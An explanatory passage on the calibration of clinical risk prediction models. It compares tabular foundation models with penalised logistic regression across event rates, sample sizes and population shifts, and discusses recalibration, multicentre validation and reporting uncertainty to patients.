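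Ebrahim compared three tabular foundation models, TabPFN-3.5, TabICLv2 and Mitra-v2, with five established methods. A tabular foundation model is a neural network pretrained on many simulated tables. It takes the development sample as input and returns risks for new patients without estimating new coefficients. The reference method was FLIC, a penalised logistic regression whose average prediction equals the event rate in the development sample.

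A model counted as weakly calibrated if its average predicted risk was within 1 percentage point of the truth (0.3 points at the 3% event rate), its intercept was within 0.1 of 0 and its slope was within 0.1 of 1. With 3,000 development patients, these shares of samples met the standard:

| Event rate | FLIC, TabPFN-3.5 and Mitra-v2 | TabICLv2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 35% to 50% | 1% to 3% |
| 10% | 63% to 78% | 8% to 13% |
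| 30% | 75% to 83% | 29% to 39% |

At event rates of 3% and 10%, no method reached weak calibration in 80% of samples at any sample size, not even logistic regression in the scenarios where it had the correct form.

Chance variation in the number of events explains much of the result at an event rate of 3%. A sample of 3,000 contains 90 events on average, with a standard deviation of about nine. Nine events more or fewer shift the intercept by about 0.1, so even a model of the correct form meets the condition on the intercept in only about two-thirds of samples. The standard is strict, but so is requiring that a predicted risk of 3% not correspond to an actual risk of 3.5%.

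TabICLv2's low shares come largely from its temperature setting. Its developers divide all log odds by a temperature of 0.9, which makes the predictions more extreme, and its slope settled near 0.9, the edge of the permitted range. With a temperature of 1, the share at the 10% event rate rose to between 62% and 71%. The published sample-size criteria for regression models also target an average slope of about 0.9, and would have required only 323 to 1,845 patients in these scenarios.

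Foundation models helped most in small samples. With 200 patients and a 10% event rate, FLIC's median calibration slope was between 0.72 and 0.75, so its predictions were much too extreme, while the slopes of TabPFN-3.5 and Mitra-v2 were closer to 1. Each foundation model's true ICI was at least 1 percentage point lower than FLIC's in 25% to 38% of the random designs, mostly those with small samples and many predictors, and was not that much higher in any of them.

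The simulation also has a "strongly calibrated" class, which is less strict than strong calibration. In addition to the weaker conditions, it requires the calibration curve to be within 3 percentage points of the diagonal for 90% of patients. Ebrahim draws this curve by smoothing the true risks of people with similar predictions, so the score that gives groups A and B 20% and groups C and D 60% would qualify.

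A closer measure is the average of |p̂ − p\*| over individual patients. Ebrahim also defines this measure but reports only the smoothed ones in the main results. In scenarios where logistic regression has the correct form, a rough calculation gives an average individual error of about 1.2 percentage points with 3,000 patients and an event rate of 10%, and about 5 points with 200 patients. With 3,000 patients, FLIC's average true ICI was between 0.6 and 0.9 points. When the model omits an interaction, the individual error is larger and more data cannot eliminate it.

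### Other hospitals and later years

All these simulations test a model on patients from its own development population. In another population, true risk can differ even among patients with the same recorded characteristics, in which case a larger development sample doesn't help. Ebrahim's analyses of real data include two large changes of population. These analyses are labelled exploratory in the article because they departed from the protocol.

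The first used a stroke trial. The models were trained on British patients, 80% of whom had died or needed help with daily life after six months, and Ebrahim tested them on patients from other countries, where the figure was 55%. The second used hospital admissions for sepsis. The death rate was 4.9% in the development data and 19% in the test data, which contained only admissions that met a stricter definition of sepsis.

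Every model failed at every development size, with median calibration intercepts between −1.1 and −1.5 for stroke and between 1.2 and 1.5 for sepsis. The changes in event rate alone would shift the log odds by −1.2 and 1.5, so the predictors accounted for little or none of the difference between the populations. Smaller differences between hospitals also affected calibration. In a trial of bleeding trauma patients, the models' median calibration slopes in 74 held-out hospitals were between 0.70 and 0.85, even with 3,000 development patients.

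Refitting the intercept and slope on 500 local patients removed most of the calibration error. For FLIC and the foundation models, the ICI fell from 0.20–0.22 to 0.014–0.023 for stroke and from 0.12–0.14 to 0.025–0.033 for sepsis. Refitting on 100 patients helped less.

Recalibration can make a model's calibration worse when the population hasn't changed. In the simulation, recalibrating models developed on 3,000 patients with data from another 500 raised the true ICI by 0.004 to 0.011 for FLIC and for two of the foundation models, TabPFN-3.5 and Mitra-v2. In one scenario with 500 development patients and a 10% event rate, recalibration on 100 patients raised TabPFN-3.5's true ICI from 0.015 to 0.035. A sample that small has only about ten events, so the new intercept is typically off by about 0.35, far more than the error it is meant to correct. Isotonic regression, which is more flexible,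 did worst. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) also found that isotonic regression and logistic recalibration can worsen the calibration of strong modern models for tabular data.

Ebrahim therefore recommends logistic recalibration on at least 500 local patients when the development sample was small or came from a different population, but not when it was large and came from the same population. Even successful recalibration does not correct errors among people with the same prediction.

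A hospital without local data needs to know how much calibration varies between centres. To measure this, Barreñada and colleagues recommend leave-centre-out cross-validation. Researchers develop the model on all centres but one, check its calibration in the remaining centre, and repeat this for each centre. A meta-analysis then combines the results into an average and a prediction interval, which gives the range of calibration to expect in a new centre.

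Even perfect average calibration across centres tells us little about calibration in any one centre. Suppose the calibration intercept averages 0 but varies between centres with a standard deviation of 0.4. In 95% of new centres it will be between about −0.8 and 0.8, so a predicted risk of 20% could correspond to an event rate from 10% to 35%. Calibration plots with random effects for each centre apply the same idea to the whole curve.

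Populations also change over time as treatments and referral habits change. Barreñada and colleagues advise hospitals to keep monitoring a model after introducing it, update it when necessary, and look for the causes of any change in performance.

### Should patients see the uncertainty?

Most models give a patient a single risk estimate. In *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (2025), Riley, Collins and colleagues argued that the uncertainty of that estimate should be reported too, because it helps people evaluate a model critically and may affect the decisions that doctors and patients make together.

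Decision theory offers an argument against giving patients a range for their risk. The expected net gain from treatment rises in a straight line with risk, so its average over an uncertain risk depends only on the average risk. If a patient's risk is equally likely to be 5% or 35%, the expected net gain is the same as for a patient whose risk is known to be 20%. The range therefore does not help a patient who has to choose now, provided the single estimate they are given is the correct average.

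The argument fails when the decision can wait. Suppose the threshold for surgery is 10%. Another test could change the decision for a patient whose risk may be 5% or 35%, but not for a patient whose risk is certainly 20%. A doctor who sees only "20%" for both can't tell which of them needs the test. Some patients may also want to know how much evidence supports an estimate before they act on it.

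This evidence can be expressed as a number of similar patients. The trade-press article *effective sample size quantifies uncertainty in individual risk* describes this approach, which Thomassen and colleagues published in 2025. For a yes-or-no outcome, the effective sample size is p̂(1 − p̂) divided by the variance of the prediction. A predicted risk of 20% with a standard error of 8 percentage points is as precise as an event rate observed in 0.16/0.0064 = 25 similar patients. Barreñada and colleagues suggest that a model could withhold its prediction when this number is below about ten. However, the prediction's variance must be estimated, and for many machine-learning methods there is no formal guarantee that the bootstrap estimates it correctly.

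The uncertainty reported with a prediction usually includes only estimation uncertainty, which is the easiest kind to calculate. In a study by Barreñada and colleagues, with 10,000 development patients, estimation uncertainty alone gave the average woman a range 4 percentage points wide, while the predictions from all the models covered 39 percentage points. They think a model's benefit to patients as a whole is reason enough to use it, even if another equally useful model would recommend the opposite treatment for the same person. They still want doctors to acknowledge the uncertainty when they discuss the options, and they call for research on how to do so when much of it can't be measured.
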